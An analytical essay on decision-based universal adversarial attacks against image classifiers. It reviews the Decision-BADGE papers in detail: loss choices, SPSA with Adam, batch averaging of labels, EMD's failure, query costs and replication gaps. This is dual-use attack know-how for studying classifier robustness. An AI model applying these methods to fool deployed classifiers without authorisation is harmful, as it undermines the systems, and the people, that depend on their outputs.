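*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) compares the loss to the Heaviside step function, which is 0 on one side of a point and 1 on the other. It concludes that the search has to stay close to the decision boundary. Duwe (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, calls the loss landscape from discrete labels "rugged".

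### The logarithm of zero

Without clipping, one wrong label makes the cross-entropy of a whole batch infinite. Even an accurate classifier usually misclassifies a few images in a batch of 256, so the loss is infinite at both queries. The difference between the two losses is then undefined, so the attacker can't use it.

The same problem arises outside adversarial attacks. In *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, El Haddad and Colombo (2024) wanted to train a small language model to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one with a different vocabulary. KL divergence is undefined here because one model can give positive probability to an item that has zero probability under the other. They replaced it with a form of EMD, which has no logarithm.

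Clipping solves the problem for an attacker, and the choice of c hardly matters. A wrong label has a loss of 16.1 when c is 10⁻⁷ and 27.6 when c is 10⁻¹². The smaller c makes every difference in loss between two queries 1.71 times as large, which only rescales the step. When the loss is computed on scores, clipping rarely has any effect because it applies only to images with a true-class probability below c.

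The factor can still cause trouble if the attacker doesn't adjust the step size for it. With ten classes, a clipped wrong label changes cross-entropy by 16.1 and the Hamming relaxation by 0.1. An attacker who switched from the relaxation to cross-entropy and kept the same step size for plain gradient updates would move 161 times as far per update. In *Decision-BADGE*, Adam would remove most of this difference.

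Some software avoids log 0 without clipping, because its cross-entropy function takes logits and applies softmax before the logarithm. If the attacker passes it a one-hot decision, softmax turns the 1 into e/(e + K − 1) and each 0 into 1/(e + K − 1). With ten classes, these are 0.232 and 0.085, so the loss is 1.46 for a correct label and 2.46 for a wrong one. The two losses differ by exactly 1 for any number of classes, so the average over a batch is again linear in accuracy.

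### What a batch of labels restores

When a loss is computed on labels alone, two nearby queries on one image usually give the same value. A universal attack compares losses over whole batches, which tie less often because the images lie at different distances from their decision boundaries.

Suppose a classifier labels five images correctly, with logit margins of 0.02, 0.15, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0. A step that lowers every margin by 0.05 reduces accuracy from 100% to 80%. Lowering them by 0.2 instead reduces it to 60%, and lowering them by 0.5 reduces it to 40%. The number of wrong labels therefore roughly measures how much the step lowered the margins, which a single label could not do.

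Yu and colleagues describe this as combining binary decisions into a continuous score. Strictly, the accuracy of a batch of 256 images can take only 257 values, about 0.4 percentage points apart. As the batch grows, the steps become finer and the average approaches a smooth function of the perturbation. Its slope depends on how many images lie close to the boundary and how quickly the perturbation changes their margins. Only images whose labels flip contribute to this slope, whereas images some way from the boundary also contribute when the loss is computed on scores.

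A larger batch also makes ties less common. Suppose that adding a trial step changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on 1% of images. An attacker who queries a single image sees no difference in 99% of comparisons. In a batch of 256, at least one answer changes in this way about 92% of the time. Changes in opposite directions can cancel, and if both directions are equally likely, about 27% of comparisons are ties. This is still far fewer than with a single image, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that their attack barely works with a batch of one.

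The improvement requires more queries, since comparing two perturbations on 256 images takes 512. The signal is also weak at the start of an attack on an accurate classifier, because few clean images lie near a boundary. A larger trial step reaches more boundaries, but the loss difference then measures the average change over a long distance, so it may not indicate the best direction at the current point.

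An attacker with only one image can't average the loss over a batch of different images, so Zhao and colleagues average it over many noisy copies of that image.

### Sampling noise and why the images should stay the same

The accuracy on a batch estimates the accuracy on all images. With N randomly chosen images, its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/N), which is 3.1 percentage points for a = 0.5 and N = 256. If the attacker drew a separate batch for each of the two queries, the difference between the two accuracies would have a standard error of 4.4 points. A small step may change accuracy by only a point, so the noise would usually hide its effect.

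Most of this noise comes from the choice of images, since some batches happen to contain more easy images than others. Querying the same images both times removes that part. An image that the classifier gets right both times contributes nothing to the difference, and neither does one that it gets wrong both times. If a share q of the images changes between right and wrong, and the true change in accuracy is d, the standard error of the difference is

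√((q − d²)/N)

Suppose a step makes 2.5% of images go from right to wrong and 1.5% go from wrong to right. Then q is 4%, and true accuracy falls by one point. The standard error of the measured change is 1.2 points with the same 256 images and 4.4 points with separate batches. Under a normal approximation, the attacker sees accuracy fall about 74% of the time with the same images and about 57% with separate batches. Separate batches would need about 3,200 images each to be equally precise.

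In each update, *Decision-BADGE* submits the same batch of images twice, once with the current perturbation and once with the trial step added. The next update uses another batch. In the example above, the attacker would still see accuracy rise about 17% of the time, and so move the wrong way. These mistakes are tolerable because the attack makes many updates and most of the steps go in the right direction.

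### Four ways to compute earth mover's distance on labels

In the table of two-valued losses, EMD is another way to count wrong labels, but in *Decision-BADGE* its success rate on labels was only about 5%. Yu and colleagues explain that EMD calculates how much data has to move to make two distributions equal, and that this "is not a direct distance metric between two decision distributions". Whether this objection holds depends on the ground cost and on which two things the attacker compares.

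An attacker could plausibly compute EMD on labels in four ways. Two compare each decision with its own true label, one treating all classes as equally far apart and the other using the distance between class numbers. The third compares the number of images in each class across the batch, and the fourth compares the sorted entries of two vectors. The table shows all four for a batch of four images with true labels 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its class-count column treats all classes as equally far apart.

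| Decisions | Accuracy | Equal costs | Class-number costs | Class counts | Sorted entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the equal-cost column rises every time accuracy falls.

### Each decision against its own label

With a one-hot decision, the earlier formula for EMD reduces to a single ground cost, d(j, t). *Unimodal-uniform Constrained Wasserstein Training for Medical Diagnosis* mentions this quantity as a possible training loss that uses only the top class. If d(j, t) is 1 for every mistake, the batch average is 1 − a, and maximising it is the same as minimising accuracy. It should then work exactly as well as the Hamming relaxation. However, an attacker who forgot to negate it would build a perturbation that makes the classifier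 more accurate, which would look like a failed attack.

With cost |i − j|, EMD is the distance between the predicted and true class numbers, so it can take up to K values instead of two. Consider a batch of ten CIFAR-10 images, one from each class. One perturbation makes the classifier assign every image a neighbouring class number, so accuracy is zero and the average EMD is 1. Another only makes it classify the airplane as a truck and the truck as an airplane. Accuracy is then 80%, but the average EMD is 1.8, so an attacker maximizing EMD prefers the second perturbation.

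EMD's guarantee in training has a corresponding limit. Frogner and colleagues' bound for multiclass problems applies to the expected ground distance between the predicted class and the true one, which they point out is not the error rate.

Even so, using differences between class numbers as the distances in EMD is unlikely to stop an attack completely. The EMD is 0 for a correct label and at most K − 1 for a wrong one, so the average can't be high unless many labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10, an average of 4.5 requires at least half of the labels to be wrong.

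Yu and colleagues observed that their perturbations tend to push all images into one class, in one case "frog". If a perturbation turned a balanced set of CIFAR-10 images entirely into frogs, the average distance in class number would be 2.7. If it turned them all into airplanes or trucks, the average would be 4.5, although accuracy is 10% in each case. A loss based on these distances would therefore steer the attack towards airplanes and trucks.

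In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the ResNet18 network. The classifier assigned only 13% of images to "airplane" when that was the target, but 63% to "truck". These attacks used the Hamming-based loss, so they don't show that a search with EMD would have found the same perturbation. But a perturbation with a high EMD and a high success rate did exist for this network, so class-number costs are a weak explanation for a 5% success rate.

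### The class counts of a batch

The attacker can also average the labels over a batch before comparing them. Averaging the decisions gives the share of images the classifier assigns to each class, and averaging the true labels gives the share that belongs to each class. The EMD between these two histograms does not depend on which image got which label. For example, if the true labels are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the decisions are 2, 1, 4 and 3, both histograms have one image in each class, so the EMD is 0 even though every decision is wrong.

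This property is well known in quantification, the task of estimating how common each class is in a set of items. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) describes it using false positives (FP), items wrongly placed in a class, and false negatives (FN), items wrongly left out of it. Classification gets worse as FP + FN grows, whereas an estimate of the class's size gets worse as |FP − FN| grows.

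The two equal-cost versions of EMD correspond to these two quantities. Every wrong label is a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the predicted one, so summing FP + FN over all classes and dividing by 2N gives the error rate, which is EMD computed image by image. Summing |FP − FN| over all classes and dividing by 2N gives EMD between the histograms.

Quantification benefits when errors cancel. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example where an imperfect classifier predicts the right number of positive items, 1,000, because it makes as many false positives as false negatives. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019), a competition on analysing tweets, used EMD to score estimates of how many tweets fall into each of five classes, from highly negative to highly positive. Neighbouring classes were one unit apart, so the score could range from 0 for a perfect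 estimate to 4. A system could get a perfect score while mislabelling many individual tweets.

Other distances would have this blind spot too. The competition used KL divergence in a related task with two classes, and KL divergence between two equal histograms is also 0. Averaging removes the information about individual images before the attacker applies any loss.

The effect on an attack is less severe than the example of swapped labels suggests. One way to turn the predicted histogram into the true one is to move each image's predicted label to its true label. The average distance moved under this plan is the average of the image-by-image EMDs. The EMD between the histograms is the smallest average distance over all plans, so it can't exceed the image-by-image average. An attacker who makes the histogram distance large has therefore made many labels wrong.

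The reverse isn't guaranteed, because errors that cancel don't add to the histogram distance. Errors don't cancel when a perturbation pushes all images into one class, because they all add to that class and take away from the others. In a balanced set with ten classes, if every image is classified as a frog, the histogram distance with equal costs is 0.9, the same as the error rate.

Histogram EMD should slow a search that has not yet found a dominant class, because swaps between classes don't change the distance. It can also reward a step that corrects some errors, if the correction makes the counts more uneven. Suppose one cat is misclassified as a dog and one dog as a cat, so the counts match. Correcting only the second error leaves one extra dog prediction, which raises both the distance and the accuracy. But *Decision-BADGE* tends to find a dominant class, so it would be surprising if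 this version had produced a success rate as low as the measured 5%.

### The sorted entries of two vectors

El Haddad and Colombo's version of EMD sorts the entries of both probability vectors from largest to smallest and adds up the absolute differences. Sorting discards the identity of the classes, which is deliberate in their case because the two language models have different vocabularies and the entries don't correspond to each other. They set every transport cost to 1, but their version still differs from the equal-cost EMD described above, which is 1 for any wrong label.

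Every one-hot vector sorts to (1, 0, 0, …, 0), so the sorted distance between a decision and a true label is 0 whether the decision is right or wrong. The average over a batch is also 0, so the perturbation never moves from its starting point.

When computed on scores, the sorted distance to a one-hot label equals 2(1 − p_max), where p_max is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. It measures how unsure the classifier is and doesn't depend on the correct class. For example, it is 0.6 for both (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) and (0.15, 0.70, 0.10, 0.05), where the classifier is equally confident in different classes. El Haddad and Colombo likewise say that their loss brings the small model's confidence close to the large model's. They combine it with cross-entropy to train the small model to identify the correct item.

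An attacker who maximises this distance on scores makes the classifier less confident. At first, this moves a correctly classified image towards the boundary. If p_max falls from 0.70 to 0.50, the distance rises from 0.6 to 1.0. But if the image crosses the boundary and the classifier becomes 60% confident in the wrong class, the distance falls to 0.8, so the attacker would undo the last part of the move. Some images would end up just across the boundary, so the attack would probably succeed partly on scores and fail completely on labels.

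A programmer could also use this version by accident. The function `wasserstein_distance` in the Python library SciPy takes two lists of values and, optionally, a weight for each value. Given two probability vectors and no weights, it treats the probabilities as the values to compare and returns the sorted distance divided by K.

A ground cost that depends on the prediction can have the same effect without sorting. *WOOD* (2021), a method for detecting inputs unlike the training data, charges 1 − pᵢ for moving probability out of class i, wherever it goes. EMD from the prediction to any one-hot label is then

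Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

and the paper proves that the choice of label has no influence on it. For (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), the distance is 0.475 for all four possible labels. It rises to 0.75 when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the four classes. When the prediction is one-hot, the sum of squares is 1 and the distance is 0, so an attacker who used this cost on labels would have no signal either.

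EMD on labels can therefore be anything from a good loss to a constant. Yu and colleagues' objection doesn't apply when the attacker compares each decision with its own label and treats all different classes as equally far apart, since the batch average is then the error rate. They say they measure the distance between the decision distributions of two batches, which sounds like a comparison of class counts. But their results for EMD, a partial success on scores and almost none on labels, look more like the sorted version. AIRLABkhu's *D-BADGE*, the code page for the 2024 journal version, lets users select a loss by name and switch from decisions to scores, but doesn't explain how the program computes EMD.

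## The experiment that compared the four losses

*Decision-BADGE* seems to be the only paper that compares the four losses directly. Yu and colleagues posted it as a preprint in March 2023, revised it in August 2023 and published a journal version, *D-BADGE*, in IEEE Access in 2024. In each version of the preprint, they run the attack with all four losses, both on class probabilities and on labels alone. The results differ a good deal between the two versions, partly because the attack changed.

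The March preprint also claims to be the first attempt to build a universal perturbation from labels. *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (2018) had already shown that such perturbations exist. That paper calls the problem very challenging because the attacker has to minimise a step function, which gradient-based optimisers cannot do. Yu and colleagues get around this by averaging the labels over a batch.

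### One update of the attack

The August version repeats the following steps, starting from some perturbation r:

1. Take the next batch of labelled images and draw a random step u, with one entry for each pixel value.
2. Query the classifier on the whole batch twice, once with r + u added to every image and once with r − u.
3. Compute the average loss for each of the two sets of answers and subtract one from the other.
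4. Pass the difference to Adam, which sets how far to move r along u, and in which direction.
5. Scale r back to the size limit.

The March version differs in the second step, where it compares r + u with r itself. This is less reliable once r has become good at fooling the classifier, because almost any random change then makes it worse. If the classifier's accuracy is 20% with r, 23% with r + u and 24% with r − u, the March version moves away from u because accuracy rises from 20% to 23%, while the August version moves towards u because accuracy is lower with r + u than with r − u. If accuracy varies smoothly along this line, it slopes downhill at r in the direction of u, so a small move towards u lowers it. Accuracy rises on both sides because of the curvature, which cancels when the attacker compares opposite points.

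AIRLABkhu's code page describes the entries of u as normally distributed. Uesato and colleagues chose +1 and −1 instead, because SPSA divides by these entries and the theory requires their inverses to have a finite mean and variance. A normal draw can be arbitrarily close to zero, so its inverse has neither. The March version avoids the problem by multiplying the loss difference by u, as NES does.

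### What Adam does to the loss difference

Adam keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, then multiplies the result by the step size α to get the update. Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up during the first updates.

This division removes the scale of the loss. Suppose the classifier gets 150 of 256 images right with r + u and 158 right with r − u. With ten classes, the batch accuracy loss differs by −0.0031. Cross-entropy clipped at 10⁻⁷, with its sign reversed so that lower is better, differs by −0.50. If recent differences have typically been about twelve images, that is 0.0047 under the first loss and 0.75 under the second. Dividing the current difference by the typical one gives −0.67 in both cases. Adam's average of past gradients scales in the same way, so Adam would take the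 same step with either loss.

Adam normally keeps separate averages for every entry of a gradient. As printed, Yu and colleagues' August algorithm applies it to the loss difference, which is a single number, before multiplying by u. The constant factor still cancels, but the running average mixes differences from unrelated random steps. With Adam's usual setting, the newest difference has a weight of 0.1 and the older ones share the other 0.9. If the differences behave like independent normal draws around zero, the result has the same sign as the newest difference only about 64% of the time. The attack would still work, because the old differences are unrelated to the current u and their effects cancel over many updates, but it would waste many queries. The released program may apply Adam in the normal way.

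Earlier attacks had also combined Adam with estimated gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes ZOO-Adam, which estimates gradients by changing one entry at a time. *BB-Patch* (2024), an attack that places a visible patch on the image, adapts a related method, ZO-AdaMM. The attack computes cross-entropy on scores and averages it over many images and different positions and distortions of the patch.

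In a supplement to the August preprint, Yu and colleagues tested how much the update rule matters. They attacked a vision transformer, a different type of network from the one in the loss comparison, 20 times with each of five update rules: the March version's random gradient-free method with Adam, the same method without Adam, plain SPSA, SPSA with another form of momentum, and SPSA with Adam. SPSA with Adam had the highest and most stable success rate. The analysis of variance gives a p-value of 3.68 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is strong evidence that the five rules are not all equally good, but it does not test SPSA with Adam against the second-best rule.

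### The size limit and the starting point

The March preprint limits the perturbation by rescaling it:

clip(r) = r · ε / ‖r‖

With the L∞ norm, this makes the largest entry equal to ε. If one entry reaches 20 and the limit is 10, the attack halves every entry, whereas the more common method would reduce only that entry to 10. As printed, the formula also enlarges any perturbation smaller than the limit. The attack then brings the altered images' pixel values back into the valid range.

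Rescaling leaves most entries below the limit. The final perturbation for the ResNet18 network had an L2 length of 399. The length would have been 554 if all 3,072 entries had been at the limit of 10, so the typical entry was about 7.

The March text describes starting the search from Gaussian noise, but its printed algorithm sets r to zero, which would make the clipping formula divide zero by zero. The starting point has little effect when the loss works, because the attack soon moves away from it. If the loss gives no signal, however, the attack never moves, and its final success rate is that of the starting perturbation.

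### The set-up of the comparison

Yu and colleagues compared the losses by attacking a ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. It classifies 95.48% of clean CIFAR-10 validation images correctly. They built each perturbation on the 50,000 training images and tested it on the validation set. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 4% of the range. The default batch size was 256.

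The March preprint defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of all altered images that the classifier gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway. An attack that did nothing would therefore have an ASR of 4.52%.

The March preprint gives 0.01 as the initial standard deviation of the random step and 10 as the pixel limit. If both were in grey levels, a step of 0.01 would hardly ever change a label, so the code presumably applies the step to pixel values between 0 and 1, where 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels. The preprint also lists the step size α as decaying from 0.0001 to 0.001, which is an increase, so the two values are probably in the wrong order.

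### Results in the two preprints

The table gives the ASR in percent for each loss. The first row is the batch accuracy loss, which Yu and colleagues abbreviate as ACC. When computed on scores, this loss is the Hamming relaxation p_t/K.

| Loss | Scores, March | Labels, March | Scores, August | Labels, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch accuracy | 40.16 | 79.76 | 72.96 | 87.22 |
| KL divergence | 73.53 | 75.79 | 87.69 | 86.72 |
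| Cross-entropy | 78.39 | 74.22 | 88.17 | 86.73 |
| EMD | 52.48 | 5.12 | 73.42 | 2.67 |

Seven of the eight figures rose between March and August. The August attack also made fewer updates: 156,000, compared with the 312,000 listed for the main ResNet18 result in the March preprint. The switch to opposite steps is a likely reason for the improvement, but the two preprints don't isolate its effect.

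In both versions, the batch accuracy loss has the highest rate on labels and cross-entropy has the highest on scores. The March preprint stresses that the best label-based attack beat the best score-based one. It gives the margin as 1.74 percentage points, but the figures in its table, 79.76% and 78.39%, are 1.37 points apart. In the August version, the best score-based attack did better, with 88.17% against 87.22% for the best label-based one.

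The text of the August preprint also contradicts its table. It still describes KL divergence as working better on labels than on scores. That was true in March, but in the August table KL divergence has 87.69% on scores and 86.72% on labels.

### Three losses that tie on labels

In the August table, batch accuracy, KL divergence and cross-entropy are within half a percentage point of each other on labels, or about 50 of the 10,000 validation images. This is expected from their definitions, since on labels each of these losses is a constant plus a multiple of accuracy, and Adam removes the multiple.

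In several places in the August preprint, Yu and colleagues report results for the label-based attack on ResNet18 with the default settings, with ASRs of 85.88%, 86.96% and 87.22%. These differ by up to 1.34 points even though the loss is the same, so the batch accuracy loss's lead of 0.5 points doesn't show that it is better.

The March figures on labels are further apart, from 74.22% for cross-entropy to 79.76% for batch accuracy, but this may not reflect a real advantage for the batch accuracy loss. KL divergence and cross-entropy differ by 4.86 points on scores in the same table, although KL divergence from the true label is the same quantity as cross-entropy. If that difference came from chance, chance could also account for most of the batch accuracy loss's lead on labels. If it came from a different definition of KL divergence, such as one with the prediction first, that definition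 would still change only the scale of the loss on labels. Other results in the March preprint vary by similar amounts. For MobileNetV2, another of the networks, the preprint gives 83.60% in one place and 86.26% in another, with the same pixel limit.

The near-tie in August also suggests that the comparison used Adam or something with the same effect. With plain updates and the same step size, cross-entropy would have taken far larger steps than the batch accuracy loss, so they probably would not both have ended up at about 87%. AIRLABkhu's code page presents Adam as an option that the user has to select.

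The abstract of the journal version similarly describes the direction of the attack's updates as the primary factor and their magnitude as secondary. If so, losses whose updates differ only in magnitude should perform alike.

The August figures may also be close together because the success rate has a ceiling. These perturbations tend to push all images into one class, and because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, a perturbation that does this can't have an ASR above 90%. Several losses could reach 87% or 88% after 156,000 updates even if some got there much faster than others, and the table gives only the final rates.

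The ceiling also affects the comparison between scores and labels. With cross-entropy, the August attack had an ASR of 88.17% on scores and 86.73% on labels. That is a small drop for losing all the probabilities, given that Ilyas and colleagues' attacks on single images needed more than two hundred times as many queries with labels. Averaging over a batch probably explains much of why the drop is so small, as the batch-size results below suggest. But a comparison after, say, 5,000 updates might have shown a larger advantage for scores.

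### Why the batch accuracy loss does worse on scores

With the batch accuracy loss, the attack's ASR was lower when the classifier returned probabilities instead of labels, by 40 points in the March preprint and 14 points in the August one. This is odd because probabilities give the attack more information.

The loss's focus on images near the decision boundary doesn't explain this, because the focus is even narrower on labels, where the attack did well.

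Another possible explanation is that, on scores, the attacker can lower the loss without changing any labels, for example by reducing the true-class probability from 0.9 to 0.6 on many images. But cross-entropy also rewards such changes, and it had the highest ASR on scores.

A more promising explanation is that the program computes the loss from logits instead of probabilities. AIRLABkhu's code page lists a `--use-logits` option, described as training the perturbation on "the scores, not the decisions". The name may not refer to raw logits, since many programmers use "logits" for any scores and the March preprint defines the classifier's outputs as numbers between 0 and 1. If the option does pass raw logits to the loss, the Hamming relaxation no longer measures what it should.

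The relaxation sums max(0, yᵢ + pᵢ − 1) over the classes, and every wrong class contributes 0 when pᵢ is a probability. If a logit zᵢ replaces pᵢ, a wrong class contributes zᵢ − 1 whenever zᵢ is above 1, so an attacker minimising the loss also tries to lower the wrong classes' logits.

Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the logits are (8, 3, −2). The terms are 8, 2 and 0, so the sum is 10. A perturbation changes the logits to (6, 7, −2), and the classifier now chooses the second class. The terms are 6, 6 and 0, so the sum rises to 12, and the attacker rejects the perturbation even though it succeeded. Another perturbation changes the logits to (7, 3, −2) and lowers the sum to 9, so the attacker accepts it even though the classifier still chooses the correct class. The loss would rank the two perturbations correctly if it used probabilities instead of logits, because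 the first lowers p_t from 0.993 to 0.269 and the second only to 0.982.

Cross-entropy would not have this problem if the program used a standard function that expects logits and applies softmax itself. Logits are also a normal input for other attack losses. For example, the SPSA attack in the Python library torchattacks computes its margin loss from logits. A margin is the difference between two scores, so the scores don't have to lie between 0 and 1.

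The hypothesis therefore explains why the batch accuracy loss did badly on scores while cross-entropy did well. It doesn't explain why that loss improved from 40.16% to 72.96% between the preprints, unless the handling of scores also changed. Rerunning the attack with softmax probabilities would test the hypothesis. If it is right, the gap between scores and labels should shrink or disappear.

### The failure of earth mover's distance

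The August preprint gives an ASR of 10.53% for random noise. The March preprint puts the usual figure at about 20%, without naming the network. On labels, the EMD attack scored below both figures in both versions, so 156,000 updates with EMD produced a less successful attack than a single random draw.

In explaining the failure, Yu and colleagues contrast EMD with the other functions, which they call well-known distance metrics. In mathematics, a metric must be zero between identical objects, be the same in both directions and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. EMD is a metric whenever its ground cost is a metric. KL divergence and cross-entropy are not metrics, because swapping the two distributions can change their value. The batch accuracy loss isn't a metric either, because it is highest when the two labels agree. EMD, the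 only one of the four losses that failed on labels, is therefore also the only one that can be a metric.

The results on scores give some further evidence about how the program computes EMD. With equal costs, EMD should perform like the batch accuracy loss on both scores and labels. In August the two had nearly the same ASR on scores, 73.42% and 72.96%, but on labels EMD had 2.67% and the batch accuracy loss had 87.22%. The same program can't have used equal costs for both, unless it treats scores and labels differently. If it computed the batch accuracy loss from logits, the similar ASRs on scores would be a coincidence.

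The version of EMD that sorts each vector's entries fits the results better, since it gives the attacker no signal on labels and a partly useful one on scores. The fit isn't perfect, because an ASR of 73% is rather high for a loss that stops rewarding progress once an image has crossed the decision boundary.

If the loss was constant, the measured ASR should be that of the starting perturbation. Starting from Gaussian noise at the full size limit should give roughly the random-noise rate, 10.53% or more. Starting from zero should give 4.52%, the classifier's error rate on clean images. The March figure of 5.12% is only 60 images in 10,000 above the clean error rate, which suggests that the perturbation started at or near zero and barely moved.

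The August figure of 2.67% is harder to explain because it is lower than the clean error rate. If it counts every wrong label, as the March definition does, the perturbation made the classifier more accurate than it was on clean images. More likely, the August evaluation counted only images whose label changed, or left out images the classifier already got wrong. Nearly unchanged images could then easily produce a rate of 2% or 3%.

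A sign error in equal-cost EMD could also produce an ASR below the clean error rate, but the same error should have ruined the attack on scores, where EMD reached 73.42%.

A constant loss is therefore the best candidate for the cause of the failure, but this is still a hypothesis. The files accompanying the August preprint include `loss_func.py` and `spsa_loss.sh`, which presumably contain the definition of EMD and the settings for the comparison. A simple test would be to print the EMD for a batch with every label right and for a batch with every label wrong. If the two values are the same, the loss gave the attack no signal.

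The result does not show that every version of EMD is unsuitable for labels, because the version that weights all label changes equally is just the error rate.

### Batch size

Yu and colleagues also varied the batch size while keeping the number of updates close to 200,000. These are the March results on ResNet18 with labels. The number of model evaluations is calculated from two queries per image per update.

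| Batch size | ASR (%) | Time (seconds) | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.49 | 2,931 | 0.4 million |
| 32 | 72.45 | 3,069 | 12.8 million |
| 64 | 75.96 | 4,132 | 25.6 million |
| 128 | 80.09 | 5,485 | 51.1 million |
| 256 | 80.38 | 8,679 | 102 million |
| 512 | 82.19 | 15,225 | 205 million |

Nearly all the improvement came as the batch size rose from 1 to 32 and ties became less common. Going from 32 to 512 added less than 10 points. Even at 32, many comparisons are informative once the perturbation has brought a good share of the images close to a boundary.

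In August, the ASR was 21.03% with a batch size of 1 and 87.71% with a batch size of 256. The first figure is about twice the random-noise baseline, so the later version did learn something from single images, but far less than from batches.

The experiment shows that larger batches make each update more effective, but not that they use queries more efficiently. A batch of 512 used about 512 times as many evaluations as a batch of one. With 12.8 million evaluations, an attacker could run 200,000 updates with 32 images each or 25,000 updates with 256 each, and the table doesn't show which is better.

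Yu and colleagues chose 256 as a compromise between ASR and running time, but running time is a poor measure of what a real attack costs. Because a graphics card processes many images in parallel, going from 1 to 32 images per batch added only 5% to the time, while an attacker who pays for each answer would have paid 32 times as much.

### Cost

Each update in the August version evaluates 256 images twice, so 156,000 updates take about 80 million model evaluations, or roughly 800 passes through the training set with two queries per image. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for a commercial service, one perturbation would cost about $192,000. The attacker pays this only once, since the finished perturbation works on new images without further queries.

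In the March preprint, Yu and colleagues compare their attack with two others and describe it as more efficient because it needs fewer updates and less time. On ResNet18, *Decision-BADGE* reached 79.76% with 312,000 updates, while SimBA, which uses scores and builds a separate perturbation for each image, reached 78.25% with 19.1 million. But each *Decision-BADGE* update takes 512 evaluations and each SimBA update takes one or two, so *Decision-BADGE* used about 160 million evaluations, while SimBA used between 19 and 38 million, or somewhat more if its published figure leaves out rejected attempts. At the end of the preprint, they acknowledge that their attack needs a huge number of queries.

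The other comparison was with the original universal attack, a white-box method that reached 73.99% on ResNet18. It took 91,945 seconds, while *Decision-BADGE* took 7,893.

The attack also requires a large set of labeled images. Yu and colleagues used the standard CIFAR-10 training images, which the victim model was presumably trained on. An outside attacker would usually have fewer images, and perhaps less typical ones.

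### How far the comparison reaches

Yu and colleagues tested the four losses on one network and one dataset, with one pixel limit and one batch size. The August table gives a ± value for each rate, but the preprint doesn't make clear how many runs these values summarise. The supplement mentions 20 repetitions for its statistical tests, but the loss comparison isn't among the tests it describes.

The attack's success rate (ASR) was quite different on other networks, so the losses might rank differently on them. In March, with the batch accuracy loss on labels, the ASR on VGG19, an older type of network, was 24.57% at a pixel limit of 7, 45.54% at 10 and 75.29% at 13. On ResNet18 it was 71.73% at 7 and 86.98% at 13. A comparison on VGG19 at a limit of 10 would be far below the 90% ceiling, so it could show differences between the losses that are not visible on ResNet18. SimBA also beat *Decision-BADGE*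 on VGG19, with an ASR of 49.44%.

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is harder still for this attack. With the same pixel limit of 10, the ASR on a small network was 0.79% in March, and it took a limit of 99 to reach 80.95%. At a limit of 10, the attack succeeds so rarely that no loss could show much of an advantage.

The comparison covers only untargeted attacks. Yu and colleagues ran targeted attacks with the Hamming-based loss, and the results on ResNet18 depended heavily on the target. The classifier assigned 91.54% of images to "cat" when that was the target, but only 10.13% to "car" and 9.88% to "horse". About 10% of the images belong to each class, so the car and horse attacks had almost no effect. This may be because label feedback doesn't show small rises in the target's probability. A targeted comparison using scores, where cross-entropy should have a clear advantage, might show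 larger differences between the losses than the untargeted one did.

No other group seems to have repeated the loss comparison. The most useful replication would be small. It would test several networks, use the same random draws for every loss, define EMD and KL divergence explicitly, and report the ASR at regular intervals instead of only at the end. With the same random draws and Adam, the three losses that worked on labels and EMD with equal costs should all produce almost identical perturbations.

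## Cross-entropy, margin and probability losses in other score-based attacks

In *Decision-BADGE*, cross-entropy had the highest success rate on class probabilities, but the comparison did not include a margin loss, which most other score-based attacks use. Studies of those attacks give some evidence on how the two losses compare and whether an attacker should use probabilities or their logarithms. Much of this evidence is indirect, because researchers often gave a reason for their choice of loss and then tested other parts of the attack.

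### What the sign of the margin shows

The margin loss, the gap between the true class's score and that of its strongest rival, can use either probabilities or logits. An attacker who receives only probabilities can still compute the logit version exactly, because softmax divides e^(logit) by the same total for every class and that total cancels in a ratio:

log p_t − log p_k = z_t − z_k

Here z_t and z_k are the logits of the true class and a rival class. The individual logits remain unknown, but the margin depends only on their difference.

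Both versions of the margin loss have the same sign because taking logarithms preserves order, and that sign shows whether the attack has succeeded. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) lists this indicator of success as an advantage of the margin loss.

Cross-entropy has no such threshold when there are more than two classes. An image is correctly classified if p_t is the largest probability, which can be as low as 1/K with K classes, so its cross-entropy can be anything from 0 to log K. A misclassified image has a p_t of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least log 2. Values between log 2 and log K can therefore occur with either a right or a wrong label. This range is 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

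Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, construct an example in this range. Here is a version with 1,000 classes, in which the attacker can reach either of two predictions. In the first, the true class has a probability of 0.0011, one rival has 0.0009 and the other 998 classes have 0.001 each, so the classifier is still right by a margin of 0.0001. In the second, the true class has 0.45 and one rival has 0.55, so the attack has succeeded.

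| Loss | Nearly uniform, right label | Two-way split, wrong label | Attacker prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | 0.0011 | 0.45 | Nearly uniform |
| Cross-entropy | 6.81 | 0.80 | Nearly uniform |
| Margin of probabilities | 0.0001 | −0.10 | Two-way split |
| Margin of log-probabilities | 0.095 | −0.20 | Two-way split |

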